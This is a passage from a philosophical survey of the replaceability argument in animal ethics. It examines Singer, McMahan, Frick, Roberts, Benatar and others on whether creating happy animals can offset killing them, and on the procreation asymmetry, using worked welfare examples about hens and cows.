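In the 2011 edition, he therefore added a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. He compared a universe without sentient beings with one in which billions of people enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work but cannot satisfy all their desires. He thought the second was obviously better, and that a universe containing only happy sheep was also better than an empty one. Neither judgement follows from the ledger alone. But if pleasure, for example, is good whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand, it can make up for a person's unsatisfied desires. Singer admitted that he had no clear way to weigh the two kinds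 of value against each other.

### Why McMahan thinks the ledger fails

McMahan argues in his 2025 paper that the debit view is untenable, though he accepts that it fits some desires, such as thirst. Satisfying thirst usually matters only if a person is going to stay alive, so he calls it a *conditional* desire, a term he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Categorical* desires, which could include wanting to finish a novel or bring up a child, give someone a reason to stay alive.

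We are born without categorical desires and acquire them all later. On the debit view, each one puts us below zero, and satisfying it only brings us back to zero. Frustrated desires leave us below zero permanently. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, the best possible life would be neutral, and no life would be worth living. The minimalist theories Vinding describes have much the same implication, but Singer wants to avoid it.

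Singer might say that we welcome new desires because they help satisfy our existing desire for a good life. McMahan replies that on the debit view a good life can only mean satisfying the desires we already have, so this does not explain why we should want new ones. He also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that being without some of the things we want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

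Adding a second kind of value creates a dilemma. Suppose a child's unsatisfied desires come to −10, while the pleasure, love and other goods in her life come to +200. To explain why it is permissible for her parents to have her, Singer has to let the goods outweigh the unsatisfied desires, which gives her life a net value of +190. But then the goods in new lives can also outweigh a murdered woman's frustrated desire to live. If killing the woman counts as −1,000, creating six such children would more than make up for it, since 6 × 190 = 1,140. Singer could avoid this by holding that no amount of other value can outweigh a frustrated preference. Persons would then not be replaceable, but it would be wrong to have children, since every child will have some frustrated preferences.

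Singer had already conceded part of this in the online discussion, when he agreed with Leslie Francis's objection that enough credits could outweigh a debit. He claimed only that a single new life, as good as the old one, does not make up for a killing. That rules out replacing a person with one other person, but not with several.

McMahan also rejects Singer's use of the non-identity problem to support replaceability. The woman who should wait three months before conceiving faces a same-number choice, since she will have one child either way, but the farmer's choice affects how many animals ever exist. If he keeps his cow, only she exists, and if he kills and replaces her, a second animal exists too. To show why this matters, McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating a new person who will live to sixty. Each choice adds sixty years of good life,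 but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to make them.

Even in same-number cases, Singer cannot fully agree with Parfit. Parfit thought that benefiting an existing person was no more important than creating one person instead of another who would be worse off by the same amount. Singer's view implies that it is more important if the existing person wants the benefit. This removes one of Singer's main reasons for thinking that the cow is replaceable, though it does not prove that she is irreplaceable.

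### How much a cow has to lose

McMahan still thinks Singer was right that some animals are replaceable, but for different reasons. In McMahan's account, the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely the individual is psychologically connected to itself at the time it would receive that good. Memories, plans and lasting desires strengthen this connection.

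Some connection to one's future remains even without memories, beliefs or character traits. Williams imagined someone who learns that she will lose all of these over the next hour, and that her body will then be tortured. She would still have reason to fear the torture, because it would happen in the same mind. McMahan infers that a simple animal or a newborn baby has some interest in its own future, though a very weak one. Killing it therefore deprives that individual of something, as well as reducing the happiness in the world.

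He thinks the impersonal reason to create a being with a good life is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who has an interest in it. He does not give a formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we take the good years an individual would lose, multiply them by the strength of its connection to those years, and count a new life at a tenth of its good years.

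| Who dies | Good years lost | Connection | Interest in living | Value of one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cow | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Woman of forty | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 8 |

On these numbers, one new hen with five good years makes up for killing the old one. Three calves would make up for killing the cow, but one would not. The ranking of the animals follows McMahan's view that cows are more connected to their futures than chickens, and pigs more than cows. He suspects that only much simpler animals live entirely in the present.

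Five new people would be worth 40, which is more than the woman's 36. McMahan recognizes this problem, and it is one reason he is not a utilitarian. He adds a moral constraint against killing. The constraint is more than one consideration to weigh against others, and it gets stronger as an individual's mental capacities increase. He thinks it is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice, although it might be in some extreme imaginary case. The constraint is much weaker for animals, but if its strength is a matter of degree, it should give pigs and cows some protection. McMahan does not work out how much, so it is unclear whether his account would permit a farmer to replace a cow.

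The account also applies to humans. McMahan accepts that some late-term fetuses and premature infants are replaceable if they have an incurable condition that would make their lives short and poor. Singer's similar claim made him notorious. McMahan argues that many people already accept something like this, because they think a pregnant woman has a reason to end such a pregnancy and conceive again. Others will think this implication shows that a being's connection to its future cannot matter so much.

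The account also has difficulty with suffering. Suppose a vet can save an animal that will then have a few pleasant days, five neutral years and finally several weeks of agony. If the animal is only weakly connected to its future, the account discounts the agony steeply and the pleasant days hardly at all, so it implies that the vet should save the animal. McMahan agrees that this is wrong and adds a separate reason to prevent future suffering, which does not depend on whether the animal has a strong interest in avoiding it now. This gives the right answer, but connection to the future then matters much more for happiness than for pain.

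In his 2015 chapter, McMahan also evaluates humane meat without counting the replacement animal. He doubts that the extra pleasure people get from eating meat instead of a vegetarian meal usually outweighs what the animal loses. Even the pleasure a pig or cow would get from eating over the next month might be worth more than that extra pleasure. If he is right, the case for killing the animal depends heavily on how much the replacement's life counts.

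### Singer's later doubts

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism. For hedonists, a person's desire to go on living doesn't matter in itself. Delon concludes that Singer can no longer use his earlier argument for treating persons differently, and that on his view persons are replaceable too, though less easily, because their lives are richer and killing them affects many other people.

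McMahan doubts that the change from preferences to pleasure matters much here. Hedonists would think no one replaceable if they counted only the welfare of beings who will exist anyway, and preference utilitarians would think everyone replaceable if they counted newly created desires. The important question is therefore whose welfare counts, and the total and prior-existence views disagree about the cow because they answer it differently.

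Singer returned to the question in *Animal Liberation Now* (2023). In the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, he had dismissed as nonsense the idea that creating a being could benefit it. He is now less certain, because most people think that parents would harm a child by knowingly conceiving it with a defect that made its life short and painful, and he finds it hard to explain why creating a happy being would not be a benefit. But he remains unsure whether it is good to create happy beings and whether this could justify killing them. In a passage quoted in *Review of Animal Liberation Now*, he also keeps part of his older view, writing that killing a being who has been planning and working towards a goal involves a particular kind of loss, which a being with no grasp of its future cannot suffer.

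Around the same time, a *Guardian* interviewer asked Singer about people who eat meat only from farms that treat animals well. "Honestly, I can't show that they are wrong," he replied, as long as the animals would not otherwise have existed, have good lives and die without suffering. Karen Davis, who founded a charity for chickens and other farmed birds, attacked this answer in United Poultry Concerns' *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), an essay named after his book. She argued that no farm meets the last condition, and asked what could justify killing a happy chicken years before she would otherwise die. Her first point, about existing farms, doesn't contradict Singer's answer, which applied only if his conditions were met. Replaceability is meant to answer the second, but Singer is unsure whether it does.

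Singer (2025) writes in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining preferences with impersonal value. Singer explains that he was beginning to doubt preference utilitarianism when the third edition of *Practical Ethics* was due. He does not defend the combination and leaves it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

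### Can utilitarians rule out replacement?

In *Killing Happy Animals*, Tatjana Višak answers by adopting the prior-existence view. On this view, utilitarians should make existing animals as happy as possible but don't have to create more happy animals. If a farmer kills a cow that had five good years left, the happiness of the cow he breeds to replace her doesn't make up for the loss. This blocks the replacement argument completely, for hens as well as people.

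The prior-existence view has serious problems, though. Besides its trouble with miserable animals, it handles choices between breeds badly. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to stock his sheds with chickens that will go lame or with healthier ones. Every bird's existence depends on his decision, so on a strict prior-existence view, their welfare gives him no reason to choose the healthier breed.

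The view also gives vegetarians only limited support. Animals bred because of a shopper's purchase are contingent, so neither their good years nor their early deaths count in judging that purchase. On the strict view, the farmer acts wrongly when he kills the cow, but her death does not count against the purchase that led him to breed her. Višak's supporters could reply that we should not pay people to do wrong in future, but this would be an additional principle.

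Miguel tries to keep the total view by rejecting the second premise. He proposes that the consequences of a sequence of actions are not consequences of any single action in it. Killing the cow does not by itself produce a calf, since the farmer must also breed, feed and look after one. The calf's good life is therefore a consequence of the whole sequence, so it cannot help to justify the killing.

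Miguel gives two other reasons to accept this restriction. Suppose you save someone's life, and a stranger has decided to kill somebody else if you succeed. It seems odd that the stranger's decision could make your rescue wrong. The restriction also helps with the worry that we never know what to do because our actions have unpredictable effects for centuries. If you spare a pregnant woman whose descendant becomes a dictator, the dictator's crimes are consequences of his actions, not of your act alone.

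One objection is that a farmer could build a machine that kills one animal and raises another at the press of a button. Miguel replies that setting up the machine is a separate action, so the new animal's life still results from a sequence of actions. A better objection is that we should judge killing, breeding and rearing as a single plan. The farmer chooses them together, and on the total view the plan causes no overall loss of value. Miguel admits that utilitarians who assess sequences may have to accept replaceability, but thinks they would first have to explain how the rightness of a plan relates to the rightness of its parts. He also says he has no answer to the case of several people who agree to act together.

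The restriction seems to exclude too much. Buying a factory-farmed chicken causes suffering only because other people then breed and confine more chickens, so Miguel's principle would stop a utilitarian from counting that suffering against the purchase. It may even exclude the cow's loss. If spared, she will have five good years only if the farmer keeps feeding her and treats her when she is ill. Those years also result from a sequence of actions, so it is hard to see why they should count when the calf's do not.

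### Rules for people who still eat meat

R. M. Hare, Singer's mentor at Oxford, accepted replaceability for animals. He argued that we wrong an animal only if we harm it overall, and that a short happy life is better for it than none. He said he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English fish farm to that of almost any wild fish, and to never existing. Delon points out that Hare's conclusion is stronger than Singer's, because it requires raising and killing animals, rather than merely allowing it, if that produces the most good. Hare thought it might do so on land unsuitable for crops.

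Hare's *two-level utilitarianism* separates critical thinking, which works out what would be best overall, from the simple rules that people should follow in everyday life. People are often biased or short of time, so they may do more good by following a rule, and feeling guilty when they break it, than by calculating welfare every time they make a decision.

Gary Varner applied this theory to animals in a 2012 book. He proposed strong protections for persons, a middle category for animals such as great apes and elephants, and a rule against killing other sentient animals unnecessarily. He placed most farmed animals in this last group and thought humane farming need not break the rule. One of his models was a plan to support rural communities on the Great Plains with wind farms and vast bison ranches. Slaughterers would kill selected bison on the spot, with as little stress as possible.

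Delon argues that two-level utilitarians should reject these proposals by their own standards, because a rule is good only if it has good effects once ordinary people adopt it. Promoting humane ranches takes time away from promoting plant-based food. A diet that allows some meat may also be harder to keep. Delon cites a 2015 study by Hank Rothgerber, which found that people trying to eat only ethically produced meat were more likely than vegetarians to break their diets, and felt less guilty about it. Experiments also suggest that eating animals lowers people's opinion of them. In one, people given dried beef credited cows with less of a mind than people given nuts did.

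Delon also uses Varner's view that loving an animal requires not seeing it as replaceable. Varner concludes that pet owners should follow rules that discourage them from seeing their pets that way, and Delon asks why farmers who claim to care about their cows should be any different. People who get another dog after theirs dies still grieve for the first one, whereas livestock farming depends on treating one animal as a substitute for another. Delon concedes that some ranchers might sincerely respect their bison and still replace them, but he doubts that many shoppers could do the same, since they never meet the animals.

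Delon's argument about what to teach people is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Vegetarians may have been more committed than other people before they chose their diets, and a change of opinion in an experiment may not last. Delon calls some of his empirical claims speculative.

Even if he is right about the effects of these rules, two-level utilitarians can believe that replacement is harmless when it doesn't worsen anyone's attitudes. *Review of Animal Liberation Now* applies similar reasoning to humans. Its author, a former student of Singer's, thinks it would in principle be good to farm happy, short-lived humans who would not otherwise exist, perhaps for their organs. He is glad people find the idea repugnant, because their repugnance may prevent worse atrocities. Anyone who thinks such a farm would be wrong even if it had no effect on outsiders has to deny that the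 good years of a new life always make up for those lost by killing, and then explain why they would in the case of a cow.

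## The asymmetry between creating miserable and creating happy animals

Replaceability depends on the idea that a new animal's happiness is a reason to create her. Many people reject this idea about human beings. They think it would be wrong to conceive a child who will spend a short life in agony, but they don't think a couple has a moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. This pair of beliefs is called the *procreation asymmetry*, and if it also holds for animals, the larder argument is weaker.

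Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defended both beliefs, and McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named them "the Asymmetry". The 1981 version allowed that there might be a weak reason to create a happy person. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, drops this allowance. Adapted to animals, the stricter version is:

- If an animal's life would contain more bad than good, that is a moral reason not to create her.
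- If an animal's life would be worth living, that alone is no moral reason to create her, though there is no general reason not to create her either.

The word "alone" sets aside effects on anyone else, such as the people who would eat her eggs.

Suppose a farmer could breed a miserable hen, whose life would contain 10 units of good and 60 of bad (a total of −50), or a contented one, with 60 of good and 10 of bad (+50). According to the asymmetry, the miserable hen's welfare gives him a reason not to breed her, but the contented hen's welfare gives him no reason to breed her. The asymmetry also permits him to breed the contented hen or neither hen. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, treats this permission as a separate claim, which is useful because some theories explain the rest of the asymmetry but fail to preserve the permission.

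### Narveson's argument from duties

Narveson was answering the standard objection that utilitarianism would oblige us to have as many children as possible so long as their happiness exceeded their misery. He replied that utilitarians should ask whether an act makes anyone happier, and that birth does not make a child happier than it was before. He imagined the king of Fervia announcing that the Fervians' general happiness will soon rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join them. Average happiness rises, but no existing Fervian gains anything. A farmer who adds a contented hen to a gloomy flock also raises the average without improving any hen's life.

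Narveson used the logic of general duties to explain why creating misery is still wrong. A farmer can comply with a duty to relieve suffering either by relieving every hen that suffers or by having no suffering hens, so he doesn't break the duty by leaving his shed empty. He does break it if he breeds the miserable hen, because she is then in pain that he could have prevented. Even a duty to make every hen happy would not require him to breed the contented hen, because if his shed is empty, there is no hen he has failed to make happy.

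This argument condemns too much. It would count against breeding a hen who bruises her foot in an otherwise delightful life, since the farmer could have prevented that pain by not breeding her. Narveson saw a similar problem with the idea that we must make everyone as happy as possible, which would forbid having any child who would fall short of that, and he doubted that we have such a duty. But the duty to prevent suffering that he accepts seems to forbid almost as much, unless it applies only to lives in which suffering predominates.

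### Singer's challenge

Singer asks why we should treat happiness and misery differently. If we do something bad by creating a miserable being, he writes, "it is difficult to explain why we do not do something good" by creating a happy one.

McMahan argues that creating a miserable hen is bad for her, even if it is not worse for her than never existing. We have a reason not to do what is bad for an individual in this way, so we have a reason not to create her. But creating a contented hen is good for her in the same way. If we have an equally strong reason to do what is good for an individual, we also have a reason to create the contented hen.

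McMahan found this argument hard to resist in 2009 but thought its implications unacceptable. Suppose the farmer can either save a sick hen who has 49 units of good life ahead of her or breed a new hen who will have 50. If reasons to save and reasons to create are equally strong, he should breed the new hen and let the sick one die. For humans, the argument implies that someone could have a stronger reason to conceive a child than to save a stranger's life. Some philosophers accept the conclusion anyway. *The sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry*, for example, defends the view that it is good to make happy people.

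Singer proposed his moral ledger partly to meet his own challenge. It counts unsatisfied desires as debts, so a miserable animal's life leaves a large debt. But nearly every happy life leaves a small one, so the ledger implies that creating almost any happy animal is wrong too.

Another response appeals to the common belief that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. McMahan argues that this belief supports only a *weak asymmetry*, on which the reason to create happiness is weaker than the reason to avoid creating misery. If happiness counts a fifth as much as misery, for example, the farmer has a reason of strength 10 to breed the contented hen and a reason of strength 50 not to breed the miserable one. Creating enough contented hens could still outweigh saving an existing animal. McMahan found the equivalent claim about people very difficult to believe in 2009, but by 2024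 he considered a weak asymmetry the most plausible view of procreation, despite serious problems. He also observed that most people who accept that there is a reason to create happy individuals recoil at calling it a duty.

### Why the prior-existence view is not enough

Neither hen's welfare counts under the prior-existence view, because both are contingent animals. This is the right result for the contented hen but the wrong one for the miserable hen.

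| | Miserable hen (−50) | Contented hen (+50) |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Reason not to breed her | Reason to breed her |
| Prior-existence view | No reason either way | No reason either way |
| Asymmetry | Reason not to breed her | No reason either way |

Some early defenders of views like this replied that we would have to end a miserable life as soon as it began. The farmer could breed the hen, but he would then have to kill her at hatching. McMahan points out that this works only if someone can always end the life before much suffering occurs, which is often impossible. He also reports the philosopher Christopher Belshaw's simpler objection that if a life would be so bad that we should end it immediately, there must already be a reason not to start it. But Belshaw recognizes that similar reasoning could support creating happy animals, since a reason to save a good life as soon as it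 begins seems to imply a reason to start it. He tries to avoid this by arguing that death is bad only for individuals who want to go on living, so we have no reason to save a newborn animal for her own sake.

Other philosophers count the misery of contingent beings but ignore their happiness. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* calls such views asymmetric and gives an example that supports them. Someone imposes a small burden on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Her act seems right, but it would be wrong if those lives didn't count. Asymmetric views imply the right answer in this case and in the farmer's, but they assume the asymmetry, so they don't answer Singer.

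### A hen with sixty units of good and fifty of bad

Most lives are more of a mixture of good and bad than those of the first two hens. Suppose a third hen would have 60 units of good and 50 of bad, so her life would be barely good, with a lifetime welfare of +10. If the bad parts count against breeding her and the good parts count for nothing, the farmer has a reason of strength 50 against breeding her and no reason to breed her for her own sake. Breeding her is then wrong unless other people's interests outweigh this reason. The same is true of the contented hen, because her 10 units of bad also count against breeding her.

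This conflicts with the claim that creating a happy individual is generally permissible. McMahan therefore distinguishes two functions the good in a life could have. It could cancel the bad in the same life, and it could give us a reason to start that life. He argues that the asymmetry assumes the good can have the first function without the second. In the possibilities below, G is the good in a life and B is the bad, a negative score is a reason against breeding the hen, and a positive score is a reason to breed her.

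| What the good in her life does | Score | Miserable hen | Mixed hen | Contented hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −B | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Cancels the bad only | G − B, but never above 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels the bad and gives a reason | G − B | −50 | +10 | +50 |

Only the middle row matches the asymmetry. McMahan calls the assumption behind it "strikingly ad hoc", because it is unclear why good things should count in one way but not in the other. On this assumption, if we add good things to the mixed hen's life one unit at a time, each of the first 50 units makes breeding her less objectionable, but the next ten make no difference.

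It may help to think of the good in an animal's life as compensation for the bad. Someone who damages a neighbour's fence has to pay for the damage, but has no reason to pay more than that, and certainly no reason to damage fences in order to pay for them. If the good in a hen's life matters only as compensation, it makes sense that it stops mattering once she is fully compensated. But this doesn't explain why the good would matter only as compensation. A sunny afternoon is worth providing for a hen that already exists, even if she has nothing to be compensated for.

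The cancelling rule also gives the mixed hen and the contented hen the same score, so it provides no reason to breed the contented one instead. McMahan raises a similar problem for Belshaw by varying Parfit's case of the woman who should wait to conceive. In McMahan's version, the child conceived now would have almost no sense of smell, so the only advantage of waiting is that a different child would enjoy food more. Most people still think the couple should wait. A defender of the cancelling rule could add a second rule that anyone who is going to create an individual should create the happier one. Narveson added a rule like this in later work, but McMahan objected that it was a concession to the impersonal theories Narveson was trying to avoid.

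### Does a unit of good cancel a whole unit of bad?

Perhaps the good things in a new life should count for less than the bad. McMahan considers someone who could give a person a benefit only by deliberately causing her an equal harm. Most people think this is wrong without her consent, even if she would have been indifferent between having both and having neither. So the benefit doesn't seem to fully offset the harm, at least when the harm is a means to it and there is no consent, which an animal that does not yet exist cannot give.

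If each unit of good cancels only 0.8 units of bad, the mixed hen's 60 units of good cancel 48 of her 50 units of bad, and her score is −2. The farmer should not breed her, even though her life would be worth living. She passes the test only if a unit of good cancels at least 50/60, or about 0.83, units of bad. A modest discount is enough to rule out breeding many animals with barely good lives, though the contented hen still passes easily.

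The discount can lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a *sadistic conclusion*. At −2 each, breeding 26 mixed hens scores −52. That is worse than breeding one miserable hen whose life contains 50 units of bad and nothing good, even though all 26 mixed hens would have lives worth living. McMahan admits that his view may have this implication, though he thinks it may be possible to avoid it.

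Belshaw goes much further than a discount. According to McMahan, Belshaw thinks that good things cannot make up for bad ones unless the individual wants them, and that animals without a desire to go on living cannot want their future pleasures in the relevant way. The mixed hen's 60 units would then count for nothing, and so would a human baby's pleasures. Belshaw accepts that this gives us a reason to kill such animals and babies for their own sake, although the interests of other people can outweigh it. McMahan replies that pleasure an hour from now can make up for a lesser pain today, even for an infant who cannot think about the next hour. This seems right for hens too, since whether a dustbath makes up for a little hunger doesn't seem to depend on whether the hen looked forward to it.

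A similar problem arises between lives. Suppose 980 hens in a flock of 1,000 will have lives at +10 and 20 will have lives at −100. The total is 9,800 − 2,000 = +7,800. But if good things cancel bad ones only within a single life, the 980 good lives can't offset the 20 bad ones, and the flock's score is −2,000. It would then be wrong to breed a large flock unless some other reason outweighed this. Thornley calls views "very hard" if they never permit creating good lives when this also involves creating bad ones. On "hard" views, good enough lives can make the combination permissible, but never required.

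The hard view fits common beliefs about people better, because every human generation includes some miserable people and few people think this makes it wrong to have another generation. But it allows one hen's happiness to outweigh another's misery, even though the miserable hen gets nothing in return for her suffering, so compensation no longer explains why happiness can offset misery. And if happiness can count against misery in a different life, it is harder to understand why it never counts in favour of creating a life.

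### Complaints

Some philosophers explain the asymmetry by asking who could complain. If the farmer breeds the miserable hen, she has a life that is bad for her, but if he doesn't breed the contented hen, no hen has missed anything. McMahan suspected in 1981 that Narveson was assuming that every wrong act must have a complainant, an actual individual for whom the act is worse. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* considers the related principle that merely possible people do not count, which many people find almost self-evident.

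This approach explains the case of the hen whose life mixes good and bad better than Narveson's duties do. If she complains about her life as a whole, the farmer can answer that the good in it exceeds the bad. Once he has answered her complaint, there is no further complaint for him to answer by pointing to more good. This somewhat supports the idea that the good in a life can cancel the bad without giving us a reason to create that life.

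In 2009, McMahan objected that nobody benefits if the farmer decides against breeding the miserable hen, just as nobody loses if he decides against breeding the contented one. If he has no reason to create happiness because nobody loses when he doesn't, he should also have no reason to avoid creating misery.

Defenders can reply that acts are wrong because of the complaints they produce, and that failing to earn someone's gratitude is not wrong in itself. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, notes the objection that this assumes an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude, and answers that many people find this way of thinking about wrongness compelling. That answer is fair, and the idea is not specific to procreation. But someone who shares Singer's doubts will want to know why gratitude matters so much less. Another problem is that if the farmer can breed either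 the mixed hen or the contented hen, the complaint theory gives him no reason to choose the contented one, because neither would have a complaint about being created.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Johann Frick defends the asymmetry at length in his doctoral thesis, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), he rejects the assumption that we should promote well-being wherever we can. He argues that our reasons to give individuals well-being are conditional on their existence.

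Promises work in a similar way. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it. You can comply with this conditional reason by making a promise and keeping it or by making no promise. You should not make a promise you know you will break, but you don't have to make extra promises just to keep them. Narveson had already made the last point in 1967. The equivalent for hens would be a reason to make sure a hen has a good life if you breed her. You would violate it by breeding the miserable hen, but you could comply with it by breeding the contented hen or by breeding no hens.

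Whether the mixed hen meets the condition depends on how it is worded. Almost no hen would meet it if it required her to be free of pain or as happy as possible. The mixed hen does meet it if the good in her life only has to exceed the bad. But then the good has to offset the bad, and the conditional form of the reason does not explain why it does.

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on another unexplained asymmetry, which in effect reaffirms the first. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick equivocates between two distinctions. Caring about individuals for their own sake is different from caring about them only if they already exist, and someone could do the former while still wanting more happy individuals. The comparison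 with promises also seems imperfect. Nothing good is lost if nobody makes a promise, because the value of keeping one lies mostly in not letting someone down. But the 60 units of good things that a contented hen enjoys seem valuable in a way that a kept promise does not.

Two related proposals also treat welfare as a condition. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* uses conditional goods to explain how a miserable life could be worse than never existing, even though a happy life is not better. Tamras's *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions* (2025) argues that a future individual's welfare can enable, disable or strengthen other reasons for or against creating her, but does not directly give us such reasons. On this view, the mixed hen's positive welfare might allow the farmer's desire for eggs to justify breeding her.

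This is a natural way to think about breeding hens for eggs, since farmers rarely breed hens for the hens' sake, but it is a less natural way to think about creating miserable animals. If a bored farmer could create a hen in agony by pressing a button, her agony would be the obvious reason not to press it, whatever other reasons he had.

### Roberts on which losses count

According to Thornley, Melinda Roberts explains the asymmetry by saying that a loss has no moral weight in an outcome where the individual who suffers it never exists. An individual suffers a loss when she is worse off than she could have been. Unlike McMahan, Roberts accepts that existing can be better or worse than never existing, so she can compare the value of each hen's life with zero.

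| | Loss if the farmer breeds her | Loss if he doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable hen (−50) | 50, which counts | 0 | Reason not to breed her |
| Mixed hen (+10) | 0 | 10, which doesn't count | No reason either way |
| Contented hen (+50) | 0 | 50, which doesn't count | No reason either way |

Roberts's account handles the mixed hen without a special rule about cancelling, because the table compares whole lives, in which the good and bad are already combined. But it relies on comparing a life with non-existence, which earlier objections to Holtug and Feit made doubtful. It also needs a reason to disregard losses in outcomes where the loser never exists. If the reason is that nobody is there to suffer them, it is unclear why they are losses at all.

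A different problem arises when improving the hen's life would make another animal worse off. Suppose the farmer already has a cow. He can breed no hen, breed a hen who will have a life at welfare level 5 in a plain shed, or give the same hen a life at level 8 in a better shed that takes some of the cow's space. The plain shed would leave the hen 3 units short of the best life she could have had, and the better shed would leave the cow 1 unit worse off. If he breeds no hen, there are no losses that count. So if the farmer must minimize the losses that count, he must not breed the hen. Yet in the plain shed she would have a good life and the cow would lose nothing.

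As Thornley points out, Roberts's claim about which losses count does not by itself commit her to minimizing them. But the problem is hard to escape for theories that explain the asymmetry by a duty to avoid harm. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, call it the problem of improvable life avoidance. They acknowledge that some sophisticated theories deal with its usual form, but prove that every theory that explains the asymmetry this way has at least one of four bad implications: a worse form of the same problem, an absurd form of sadism, permission to allow unlimited harm, or moral dilemmas in which every available option is wrong. They doubt that any other kind of theory could support the asymmetry while avoiding all four.

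The proof makes it less likely that a small change to Roberts's account, or to one like it, will remove every difficulty. It does not show that the asymmetry is false, because someone might keep the asymmetry by accepting, for instance, that moral dilemmas occasionally occur.

### Benatar's argument against creating anyone

David Benatar accepts that we should not create miserable beings and need not create happy ones, but he thinks that creating happy ones harms them too. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

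On Benatar's view, the mixed hen's 50 units of pain are bad if she exists, and their absence is good if she never exists, so non-existence is better in this respect. Her 60 units of pleasure are good for her if she exists, but their absence is not bad if she never exists. Benatar concludes that her pleasure gives existence no advantage over non-existence. By the same reasoning, coming into existence harms even the contented hen, whose only pain is a sore foot. Benatar concentrates on humans, partly because people find the conclusion hardest to accept about themselves, but in *Better If We Never*, an online copy of his book, he extends it to all sentient beings.

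Benatar argues that these claims best explain the asymmetry. But most people who accept the asymmetry also believe that having a happy child is permissible, and his explanation implies that it isn't, unless benefits to others justify having the child. It is odd to support a theory with some of our common beliefs about procreation when the theory implies that a closely related one is false.

McMahan also questions why Benatar treats pain and pleasure differently. Benatar says we do not regret, for the sake of a person who would have been happy, that he was never born. But we also cannot feel relieved for the sake of a person who would have been miserable, because he does not exist. If the absence of misery is good although it is good for nobody, Benatar needs to explain why the absence of happiness could not be bad although it is bad for nobody. McMahan interprets Benatar's view as denying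 that the good in a new life can even cancel the bad. On this reading, the view amounts to the top row of the earlier table, where every hen gets a negative score.

Benatar's view is consistent, and someone strongly convinced that creating happiness never matters may find it hard to avoid. But it implies that one sore foot makes an otherwise delightful life a harm, which is much harder to believe than the claim that good things can make up for bad ones.

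### Broome's problem for neutrality

John Broome raised a different problem, which does not depend on why creating happy beings is optional. People often explain the option by saying that adding a happy being to the world is neutral, in the sense that the outcome is exactly as good with her as without her. Suppose the farmer has three choices, and nobody else's welfare is affected:

- A: no hen
- B: a hen with a lifetime welfare of 1
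- C: the same hen with a lifetime welfare of 5

If adding a happy hen is neutral, B and C are each exactly as good as A. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third must be equally good, so B and C are equally good. But C is clearly better than B, because it is better for the hen and worse for nobody. At least one of these claims must therefore be false.

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) accepts that Broome's argument defeats unrestricted neutrality and proposes that adding individuals is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for them. C is then as good as A, but B is not, because C would be better for the hen. Roberts thinks that adding a perfectly happy individual can make things worse even if nobody else loses. If B is worse than A, the ranking is consistent, with A and C equal and both better than B.

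If the restriction covers every imaginable outcome, hardly any hen's existence is neutral, since we can nearly always imagine her with a slightly better life. If it covers only the farmer's options, B is worse than A when he could provide C, but just as good as A when he couldn't. It seems strange for the comparison between A and B to depend on whether C is available. Roberts says her restriction can be relaxed in various ways, and perhaps one of them avoids this result.

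Another reply is that A and B are incomparable because they contain different numbers of animals, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A can be incomparable with both B and C while C is better than B, so the contradiction disappears. The philosopher Ralf Bader defends the view that populations of different sizes are always incomparable.

But incomparability can keep a real loss from making an outcome worse. Suppose the farmer has a cow with a lifetime welfare of 10. One plan adds a hen at 1 and leaves the cow at 10, while another adds the same hen at 5 but reduces the cow to 8. If we add up the two animals' welfare, the second plan is better, since 13 is more than 11. If the second plan were worse than adding no hen, the first would be worse still. But the first is incomparable with adding no hen, so the second cannot be worse, even though the cow loses 2 units.

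It may be better to express the asymmetry as a claim about what the farmer may do, without claiming that the outcomes are equally good. He may choose A or C, but not B if he could provide C without any sacrifice. If B is the only alternative to A, he may choose B. These claims are consistent because whether an act is permissible often depends on the agent's alternatives. McMahan's statement of the asymmetry is already about reasons for acting, so Broome's problem does not refute it directly. This version still has to address cases where providing C requires a sacrifice from someone else, which is where improvable lives pose a problem.

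### What is left of the larder argument

If the asymmetry holds for animals, despite these difficulties in explaining it, there is no reason to buy free-range eggs just so that farmers will breed more happy hens. Stephen cannot claim that vegetarians fail the pig by reducing the demand for bacon, and his hope that farming will increase the total amount of life gives nobody a duty to support farming. If the weak asymmetry is true instead, there is some reason to create happy animals, though it may be too weak to amount to a duty.

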